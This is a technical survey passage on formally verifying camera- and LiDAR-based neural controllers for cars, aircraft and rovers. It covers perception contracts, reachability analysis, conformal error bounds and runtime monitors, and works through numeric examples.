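In many vehicles, a network only estimates the position from the image, and a conventional formula computes the steering from that estimate. A proof can then replace the images with a limit on the estimate's error. Let p be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres and q the perceived offset:

p(t+1) = p(t) − 0.5 q(t), with |q(t) − p(t)| ≤ e.

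Writing the error as r = q − p gives p(t+1) = 0.5p(t) − 0.5r(t). If |p(t)| ≤ c, then |p(t+1)| is at most 0.5c + 0.5e, which is no more than c when c ≥ e. If c < e, an error of −e takes the car from c to 0.5c + 0.5e, which is outside the interval. So [−c, c] is an inductive invariant exactly when c ≥ e. A car with 0.668 metres of room on each side can therefore tolerate errors of up to 0.668 metres at every step for an unlimited time.

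A single limit on the error is stricter than necessary. The car stays within [−0.5, 0.5] as long as q lies between 2p − 1 and 2p + 1.

| True offset | Perceived offsets that keep the car inside | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 to 0 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

At the right-hand edge, an estimate 1.5 metres too far to the right is harmless because it makes the car steer back across the lane, but an estimate more than 0.5 metres too far to the left makes the car steer outwards.

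The table is a simple perception contract. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define a contract as a relation between true values and estimates. Every estimate the contract permits must keep the system inside a given invariant. They prove that the system is safe if its perception always meets the contract and the vehicle model covers everything the real vehicle can do. Standard tools can check that a contract preserves the invariant. However, they argue that nobody can prove that the perception meets the contract, because no formal definition determines which images belong to which state, so they test whether it does.

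A network that maps images directly to steering commands produces no estimate to check, but an engineer could apply the contract to the command instead. If the command u moves the car from p to p + u, the contract would require u to lie between −0.5 − p and 0.5 − p.

### Testing a lane detector against a contract

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, studied a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a straight lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a 512 by 256 colour image. Other software uses them to estimate the car's offset d and heading error ψ, and a standard formula gives the steering angle:

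δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / 2.8), limited to ±0.61 radians.

They divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, the method has three steps:

1. Fit a linear formula to LaneNet's estimates, which captures its average bias in that cell.
2. Find the nearest estimate to this average that would break the invariant from some state in the cell. The distance to it sets the radius of a safe circle.
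3. Run LaneNet on at least 300 test images and count the estimates that fall inside the circle.

Computing the circles took about 7 to 10 seconds per cell. Hsieh and colleagues then used CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, to confirm that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every estimate inside the circles. The images are used only as data in the first and third steps, so no part of the proof concerns LaneNet itself.

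The first invariant required that the combined error V = √(d² + ψ²) never increase, and cells around the lane centre scored close to zero. The worked example has the same problem. If |p| may not grow, q must lie between 0 and 4p, so when the car is 1 centimetre to the right of the centre, the estimate must be between 0 and 4 centimetres. Hsieh and colleagues then required only that V stay at or below 1.27. The failures around the centre disappeared, but cells where the car is far from the centre and points outwards still failed.

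Under the relaxed rule, a car could satisfy the invariant and still reach a state that the contract does not cover. For example, a car at the lane centre with a heading of 20 degrees has V = 0.35, well within the limit, but the grid stops at 15 degrees. A complete proof would need more cells or an invariant that also limits the heading.

The test scores also fall far short of guaranteeing safety for unlimited time. With the finest grid, several cells scored above 90%. Even if all 300 images in a cell complied, a binomial calculation would show, with 90% confidence, only that at least 99.2% of such images comply. At ten images per second, a 0.8% failure rate could mean a violation about every 13 seconds. Hsieh and colleagues use a more general formula, which gives a lower limit of 93.8% for the same result.

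The study was repeated with a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, using a different vision network and steering system. Scores again rose with finer grids and fell near the equilibrium.

A circle can exclude many harmless estimates. Astorga and colleagues instead use a learning algorithm that proposes a decision tree as the contract. An optimiser searches for estimates that the tree permits but that would break the invariant, and the algorithm revises the tree until the optimiser finds none. For the same car at speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, this produced contracts for all 40 regions of the state space. They accepted some contracts when the optimiser returned only false counterexamples caused by numerical approximation, and they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

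In 30 of the regions, all of LaneNet's estimates on the training images preserved the invariant. In the other ten, some did not, so the contracts had to exclude part of LaneNet's output. Astorga and colleagues say that, with LaneNet, the car is unsafe from some starting states. A contract can therefore be correct and useful even when the perception system fails to meet it.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later extended contracts from lane keeping, with 3 state variables, to automated landing systems with 6 and 12. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) added the requirement that a measure of error decrease, so that the vehicle settles instead of merely staying within limits. It used rendered images and Google Earth to find conditions in which a landing system remains stable. In the worked example, such a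 contract could require the error to be at most 80% of the true offset, which would then shrink by at least 10% at every step.

*Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests its contracts with a quadcopter's camera, but they contain the true value only with high probability. This is a serious weakness for a proof without a time limit, because a contract that holds for 99.9% of frames fails on average once every 200 seconds at five frames per second.

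### Reusing a control strategy with a safety proof

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, transfers the safety proof of an existing control strategy to a neural network. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. Ten times a second, it chooses between holding its speed and braking at B = 5 m/s². The car can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2Bd,

which serves as the invariant. Holding speed for T = 0.1 seconds is safe if the car could still stop afterwards:

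v² ≤ 2B(d − vT).

These conditions define a control envelope, a rule for which commands are permitted in each state. The car may always brake, but it may hold its speed only if the second condition is true. At 10 m/s, it must therefore brake once the obstacle is less than 11 metres away.

An engineer can prove an envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers unlimited time, including the moments between decisions. VerSAILLE then derives a one-step check of whether, for any state in the invariant, the network gives a command that the envelope forbids. If a sound verifier shows that it never does, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network.

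These conditions contain v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight pieces and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the original condition there with an exact solver. This makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks.

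The tests used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with a separate 270-ReLU network for each previous advisory. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the eight networks checked never gave an advisory that led to a collision from inside the invariant. The check excluded the advisory that no action is needed. The other six networks were unsafe. In one case, the network reversed its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. A partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending also found failures in the two networks that had passed.

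These networks read numbers such as relative height and vertical speed. Verifying a camera controller would also require a camera model, and Estornell and colleagues designed theirs to work with tools for state-based controllers. A perception contract, which bounds the error in the controller's estimates, would be easier to add. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, the car at 10 m/s must brake whenever the estimate is below 13 metres instead of 11.

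### Checking the network and the vehicle separately

VerSAILLE requires an envelope, but an engineer may have only a candidate invariant. In that case, Condition 2 combines the network with the vehicle dynamics in one formula. General-purpose solvers can handle the dynamics but are too slow for large networks, while network verifiers often cannot express the dynamics.

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2024), Zhou and Tripakis divide the invariant into pieces and use a network verifier to bound the commands for each piece. A general solver then checks that the vehicle stays in the invariant for every state in a piece and every command within that piece's bounds. If a check fails, they divide the invariant more finely.

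The lane example shows how this works and where a perception contract would fit. Let e = 0.5 and take [−1, 1] as the candidate. If the whole interval is one piece, q ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 and the steering correction −0.5q from −0.75 to 0.75. The car could apparently reach 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the check fails. Cutting the interval at −0.6, 0 and 0.6 is enough:

| True offset | Steering correction | Next offset |
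|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | −0.55 to 0.25 | −0.55 to 0.85 |
| 0.6 to 1 | −0.75 to −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.95 |

The two pieces on the left are mirror images, so the car always stays within [−1, 1]. The contract affects the calculation only by widening the range of q for each piece.

Zhou and Tripakis tested nine networks that steer a point around a plane, the largest with two layers of 1,024 neurons. The networks read the point's two coordinates, not images. The method took less than six seconds for each network, whereas a general solver working on the whole formula finished only three of the nine within an hour. If the candidate set is inductive, some division into pieces proves it, but the method might never find one. The user also has to supply the candidate set.

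### Certificates and behaviour that must recur

An invariant can also be written as a barrier function, which is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. The system can never move from a state where the function is non-negative to one where it is negative. A neural network can learn such a function, but a verifier still has to check it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that this check becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows, and propose checking only states near the current one while the system runs.

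Barrier functions prove that something never happens, so they cannot prove that a car keeps returning to within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. This is an omega-regular property, one of a class that includes everything linear temporal logic can express. Proving it requires a measure of progress, such as the car's distance from the centre. In the lane example with e = 0.1, a car more than 0.2 metres from the centre gets at least 0.05 metres closer at every step, so it cannot stay that far away forever.

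*Verifying Omega-regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses closure certificates, which are functions of two states instead of one. Such a function can describe how a later state relates to an earlier one, and so show that a run cannot visit certain states infinitely often. The method can prove that omega-regular properties hold for systems without noise, and that they hold with probability 1 for noisy systems.

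These certificates are defined over vehicle states, not images. For a camera controller, a perception contract would have to bound errors tightly enough for the vehicle to keep making progress. If e = 0.3, the lane-keeping car could stay 0.3 metres from the centre forever, so no valid certificate could prove that it returns to within 0.2 metres. A proof that a property holds with probability 1 would also need the contract to describe how likely different errors are.

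### Generating the assumption from the controller

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model the controller and the dynamics with a finite number of states, then work backwards from failure to compute what the perception system must do.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps from the centreline, and 3 is off the taxiway. A correct estimate moves the aircraft one step closer to the centreline, or keeps it on the centreline if it is already there. A wrong estimate moves it one step further out. The backward search rules out a wrong estimate at step 2. It allows wrong estimates at steps 0 and 1, because a correct estimate at step 2 can still bring the aircraft back. The resulting assumption allows two wrong estimates in a row from the centreline, but not three.

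The assumption about perception is the weakest possible one, so a perception system satisfies it if and only if the whole modelled system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues generated such assumptions for a taxiing system that estimates its position with a large image network. Their proof covers the controller and dynamics but not the camera or the network. They consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and suggest using the assumption to train and test the network and to monitor its estimates during operation. A camera model could help with that missing proof only if a verifier could also handle the network.

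### Errors that share a cause

If every estimate meets the contract, the cause of the errors does not matter, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every step. Shared causes matter when a few estimates break the contract.

In the lane example, suppose the contract limits the error to 0.1 metres, which keeps the car within 0.1 metres of the centre, but one frame in 1,000 produces an estimate 1 metre too far to the left. A single bad frame takes the car at most 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 metres to the right, still within the limit of 0.668 metres. A second bad frame immediately afterwards takes it outside the lane, wherever it was before.

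If bad frames occur independently, two in a row happen about once in a million frames, or once every 56 hours at five frames per second. If a wet patch of road or low sun causes the errors, they will probably come in groups. If the same share of bad frames comes in groups of five, the car leaves its lane about every 17 minutes. A test that measures only the share of bad frames cannot distinguish the two cases.

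*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by studying TaxiNet, an image network from Boeing that estimates where an aircraft is on a taxiway. TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. If half of all runs take place in each condition, the average accuracy is about 72.6%. A model that uses this average at every step gives a chance of about 2 in a million for ten wrong estimates in a row. With separate models for light and dark, and independent errors within each, the chance is about 220 in a million.

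Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate probabilistic model for each condition. They count how often the network gives each estimate in each state and combine these frequencies with the controller and dynamics. For a fixed number of steps in one condition, called a scenario, the result is a matrix A and a vector b. A gives the probabilities of moving between safe states, and b gives the probability of failure from each safe state. The probability of failure over two successive scenarios is

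b₁ + A₁b₂,

because the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Further rules bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is unknown. Watson and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet and to a simulated race car with a laser scanner.

These results cover sequences of any length, but the bound can grow with the length. If each scenario has a failure probability of 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 scenarios is about 10%. Unlike a contract, the method can measure the risk when the perception system sometimes makes dangerous errors. It requires accurate error frequencies for every state and condition instead of a limit on the error.

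Within each condition, the model still draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the previous one. The model in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly draws a new state of the environment at each time step. A scratch on the lens or a worn stretch of centreline could cause the same wrong estimate in many successive frames. Neither model would represent this unless its state included the scratch or wear, or a separate scenario covered it.

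When a controller reads several frames, an error shared by all of them can cancel out, as a shared pixel disturbance does. For example, a controller might calculate the car's sideways speed from two estimated positions 0.2 seconds apart. If each position can be wrong by 0.1 metres in either direction, the speed can be wrong by 1 m/s, but it is correct when both errors are the same. The contract should therefore limit how quickly the error changes as well as its size. If the error changes by at most 0.01 metres between the two estimates, the speed is wrong by at most 0.05 m/s.

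The invariant would then have to include the previous error, because that error limits the next one. The contracts of Hsieh, Astorga and their colleagues treat each frame separately and cannot express this limit. The assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues generate describe whole sequences of true states and estimates, so they could express it, though adding the previous error would make the models larger.

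## How far a proof about a model holds for the real system

A sound proof covers only the modelled system, and the real one can differ from the model in several ways:

- The camera records images that the camera model does not reproduce exactly.
- The road contains things the model leaves out, such as a puddle, a temporary sign or a second car.
- The vehicle moves differently, for example because its tyres slip or its brakes have worn down.
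- Commands take effect late, because the camera, the network and the steering motor all need time.
- The computer rounds its numbers, while most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, so even the order of additions can change a network's output.

A short delay can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a car's offset from the lane centre follows p(t+1) = p(t) − 1.2p(t) = −0.2p(t). The car returns to the centre almost at once. If each command is instead based on the previous image, then p(t+1) = p(t) − 1.2p(t−1), and the car swings from side to side, with the swings growing by about 10% per step. An engineer can model a known delay by also tracking the previous state, as for a window controller, but a proof that leaves out the delay covers only the first equation.

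### Carrying the difference through the loop

A formal link between the camera model g and the real camera would be a proved limit on how much their commands differ. For every state s that the car can reach, and every image o that the camera can record there, some permitted latent input z would have to satisfy

|C(o) − C(g(s, z))| ≤ ε.

One matching z is enough, because the closed-loop proof covers every z. If the proof assumes steady lighting, the same z has to match for the whole drive. For a controller that takes a window of images, the condition has to hold for whole windows instead of single images.

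The verifier can then add an error r to every command, with |r| ≤ ε, and an error w to every next state to allow for imperfect dynamics. In the earlier lighting example, the modelled car stays within 0.5 metres of the centre and the lane allows 0.668. With the extra errors,

p(t+1) = 0.9p(t) + 0.1z(t) + r(t) + w(t).

If r and w together never exceed e in size, the car stays within 0.5 + 10e metres. The proof therefore holds for the real car only if the camera and the dynamics together cause an error of at most 1.7 centimetres per step.

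None of the studies covered here proves such a limit for a real camera, and perception contracts leave the same gap. Studies of camera models usually report the average error on test images, which is much weaker than a limit. The MountainCar camera model of Geng, Li and colleagues had an average command error of 0.018 on a scale from −1 to 1. An error of 0.9 in one frame out of 50, with no error in the others, would give the same average.

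### Verified controllers on a real racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified a set of controllers in a model and then tested them on a real car, a tenth of normal size, that drives through hallways with right-angle turns. Ten times a second, a network reads distances from a LiDAR scanner and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

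The sensor model calculates where each ray hits a wall. A ray at angle φ from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away has length d/cos φ. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree can change the length of a ray at 75 degrees by 27 centimetres, but the length of a perpendicular ray by less than a millimetre. Small uncertainties in heading therefore become large uncertainties in some of the network's inputs.

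Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that read 21 rays each, using the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. Each controller has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. Their tool, Verisig, cut the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and into smaller ones if the proof failed.

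Ten of the twelve proofs succeeded, taking between one and six and a half hours per piece on average. Analyzing the network took less than a fifth of that time. Most of the rest was spent on the car and the sensor, partly because the analysis splits whenever a ray could hit either of two walls. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but for one controller Verisig verified 98 of 100 pieces with 41 rays and finished none with 61.

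Each of the twelve controllers then drove the car ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the same hallway without covers. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Result of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
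| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered hallway, the verified controllers crashed in 10 of their 100 runs, although the proofs had ruled out crashes in the model. The two controllers without a proof did at least as well, so these runs give little support to Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. In the uncovered hallway, the controllers that were easiest to verify did best. They may be less sensitive to their inputs, but six of the seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

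Reflected laser beams caused the crashes. A beam that bounces off a shiny surface does not return to the scanner, which then registers no obstacle in that direction. The covers did not fully solve the problem. The sensor model was otherwise accurate, with more than 90% of unreflected beams within 5 centimetres of the prediction when the car stood still.

Removing five rays near the turn in simulation produced similar failures. Two DDPG controllers were safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. In the real-car runs without covers, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The researchers could not train a controller that tolerated missing rays, and suggested that a recurrent network might. Such a network could use a scan from a tenth of a second earlier to infer that a wall is still there.

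The newer proofs by Akinwande and colleagues and by Estornell and colleagues handle images instead of 41 rays, but both groups worked only in simulation, so neither repeated the comparison with a physical vehicle.

### Error bounds from sampled runs

Another approach measures perception errors instead of modelling the sensor. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems in which a network estimates part of the state and a known controller acts on the estimate.

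Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit for a new one. In the simplest version, an engineer records N runs and sorts the largest perception error from each, from smallest to largest. For a failure probability α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The largest error in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

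A verifier can then compute reachable sets that allow for any error up to the limit. If the dynamics are correct, the car can leave these sets only after an error has exceeded the limit. The whole run therefore stays inside them with a probability of at least 95%.

The guarantee would be much weaker if it applied to each step separately. If every step of a 90-step run has a 95% chance of staying within the limit, and the steps are independent, only about 1% of runs have no violation. To guarantee 95% for the whole run by adding up the risks, the limit for each step would need a failure probability of 0.05/90, which takes at least 1,799 calibration runs. The method that uses the largest error in each run needs only 19, and it allows for errors that share a cause because it does not assume that frames within a run are independent.

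The 95% probability is taken over the whole procedure of drawing the calibration runs, computing the limit and drawing one new run. The new run has to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, with the same controller, so a different road or camera invalidates the guarantee. The probability is also an average over conditions. If 4% of runs take place in fog, the error could exceed the limit in every foggy run without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't restrict how far an error can exceed the limit.

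A single limit on perception error is looser than necessary in most places if perception is poor in only a few. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and calculate a limit for each. With five regions, each could have a failure probability of 1%, which adds up to 5% for the run. Their experiment used MountainCar with blurred 400-by-600-pixel images. Of 2,000 calibration runs, they used 500 to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to set the limits, because reusing the same runs for both could make the limits too optimistic. They then tested the limits on another 2,000 runs. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method that sets a separate limit for each time step.

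| Method | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within all limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Limits by time step, best result | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Using seven regions gave sets about a fifth narrower than the earlier method's, but took five times as long because the analysis splits whenever a set crosses into another region. The paper also applies the approach to a racing car of the same scale as the one from 2020, with LiDAR and a conventional controller, and adds a step that merges similar branches to keep the analysis manageable.

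### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a form of backward reachability that finds the worst outcome from every state. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of a runway, with negative values for an aircraft that has left it. In discrete steps, the worst margin over the next T steps is

V_T(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V_{T−1}(x′),

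where x′ ranges over the next states that the permitted errors can cause, and V₀ = l. If V_T(x) is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure within T steps. In continuous time, a differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation replaces this rule, and software solves it numerically on a grid of states.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply this to controllers that act on an imperfect estimate of the state. They ran a taxiing aircraft's perception network on simulator images, measured its errors, and chose limits that covered a given share of them. An aircraft that starts on the centreline at 5 metres per second provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within the chosen limits, for limits that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

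That percentage is the share of individual images, rather than whole runs, that stay within the limits. If the controller takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, only 53% of 20-second runs would stay within the limits throughout. Most of the other runs might still be safe, but the proof does not cover them.

The method also helps with controller design. The original controller was unsafe at 99.7% coverage, but Lin and colleagues found other settings that were safe. A controller that reacted too strongly to its estimated offset overcorrected and steered the aircraft off the runway. One that relied too heavily on its estimated heading let the aircraft drift off while the estimate showed it aligned with the centreline.

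In a second test, a rover had to avoid obstacles. The method found many unsafe states that 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed, because random errors rarely combine in the worst possible way. In a simpler version with one obstacle, the region that the star-set tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the method's. Part of that gap could come from the grid, because numerical solutions are approximate. A strict proof would also need a bound on the error between grid points.

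### Searching a simulator for failures

In the earlier *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal used the same mathematics to look for failures instead of proving safety. They divided the taxiing aircraft's position and heading into a grid of 101 by 101 by 101 points. At each point, a flight simulator rendered the full colour image and the controller gave its command. They then computed which states lead off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a complete run from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

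One failure began to the right of the centreline, 110 metres along the runway. The network's estimates followed a marking at the side of the runway instead of the centreline, and the aircraft steered off. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers painted over the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one failure of this kind.

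This approach needs no simplified camera model, so its images are much closer to real ones than those in most proofs. But it checks only the grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, so it could miss a failure between them. Finding no failures also proves nothing about a different runway or a real camera.

### Checking a proof's assumptions while driving

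A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, designed one for an Audi network that reads a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the network on the training images and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output.
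2. Prove the property for every combination of values within these ranges, analysing only the layers that follow.
3. While the car drives, compare the neuron values for each image with the ranges, and raise a warning if any value falls outside.

The proof applies to every image that passes the check, whether it comes from a simulator or a real road. The proof needs no camera model, and the verifier can skip the large early part of the network, but the result is open-loop.

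Ranges alone were often too loose because they don't capture how neurons' values relate to each other, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons' values.

To express a condition such as "the road bends right", they trained a second network to recognise it from the same neuron values. They proved that when this second network detects a right bend, the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead. The proof does not cover images of any right bends that the second network misses. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did no better than chance, probably because the layers near the output no longer contain that information.

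Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, used recorded ranges on a small camera car. When a value left its range during driving, they widened the range and repeated the proof. Much of the old proof often remains valid, because the wider range may still lead, a few layers later, to values that the old proof covered. Rechecking took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. As with the Audi network, the proof left out the convolutional layers that process the image.

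The same idea could help with recurrent controllers. An engineer could record the range of each value in the hidden state, prove a bound on the command for all hidden states within those ranges, and check the hidden state at every step. This avoids a difficult proof of an inductive invariant, but the check will raise an alarm if the hidden state leaves those ranges.

### What a monitor can detect

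During a drive, a monitor doesn't have the true positions of the car or the pedestrians, so it has to check the network's output indirectly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list ways to do this: comparing different sensors, applying physical laws, and looking for objects that vanish between frames or unusual values inside the network. The network's own confidence is unreliable. When they gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

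Unusual neuron values indicate an unfamiliar image, but not necessarily a wrong answer. An unfamiliar image can cause no error, and a runway marking that resembles a centreline could cause one while producing ordinary values.

A monitor can estimate the safety margin directly from recent images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate this margin, called robustness, for temporal formulas about the recent past, such as "the space ahead was clear throughout the last 1.6 seconds". The monitor certifies a formula as true if the estimate exceeds an error allowance calculated by conformal prediction. An operator can combine the formulas in new ways without retraining the network.

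They built two versions. One directly estimates the lowest and highest margins over a period, while the other estimates the current margins at each step and assembles the history from those estimates. They tested both on traffic recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, using overhead pictures drawn from the recorded positions rather than images from the car's cameras. The space ahead was clear almost all the time. The table shows how often each version could certify that it was clear with 90% confidence. That confidence applies either to one random moment in a recording or to every moment in it.

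| Period covered | Direct, random moment | Assembled, random moment | Direct, every moment | Assembled, every moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 98.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 78.8% |
| Last 0.4 s | 96.9% | 91.0% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| Last 1.6 s | 85.5% | 74.4% | 40.7% | 65.5% |

The stronger guarantee changes which version is better. Even with the better version, the monitor fails to certify the last 1.6 seconds so often that a car that stopped at each failure would stop constantly. The certificate also covers only the past, so it does not show that the space ahead will stay clear.

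### Why an alarm needs a safe response

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still respond safely. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to detect that the network has missed an obstacle, the car needs 15. The response also has to work without the faulty information. Braking in a straight line does not need that information, but on a bend it could take the car out of its lane.

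Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, connect the alarm to a fallback controller. They compute which states lead the taxiing aircraft off the runway at different times of day and in different cloud conditions, then train a detector on images from those states. The detector is therefore meant to flag images that lead to failure rather than all perception errors, many of which are harmless. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee on the share of failure images that the detector catches. Catching them prevents a failure only if the fallback controller can recover from the aircraft's current state.

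In the rover study by Lin and colleagues, the proof also covers how the rover responds to growing error in its position estimate. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the permitted error grows by 0.1 metres every second. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they calculate how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might reach a state from which it would hit an obstacle even with the lights on. The rover switches its lights on before that time runs out.
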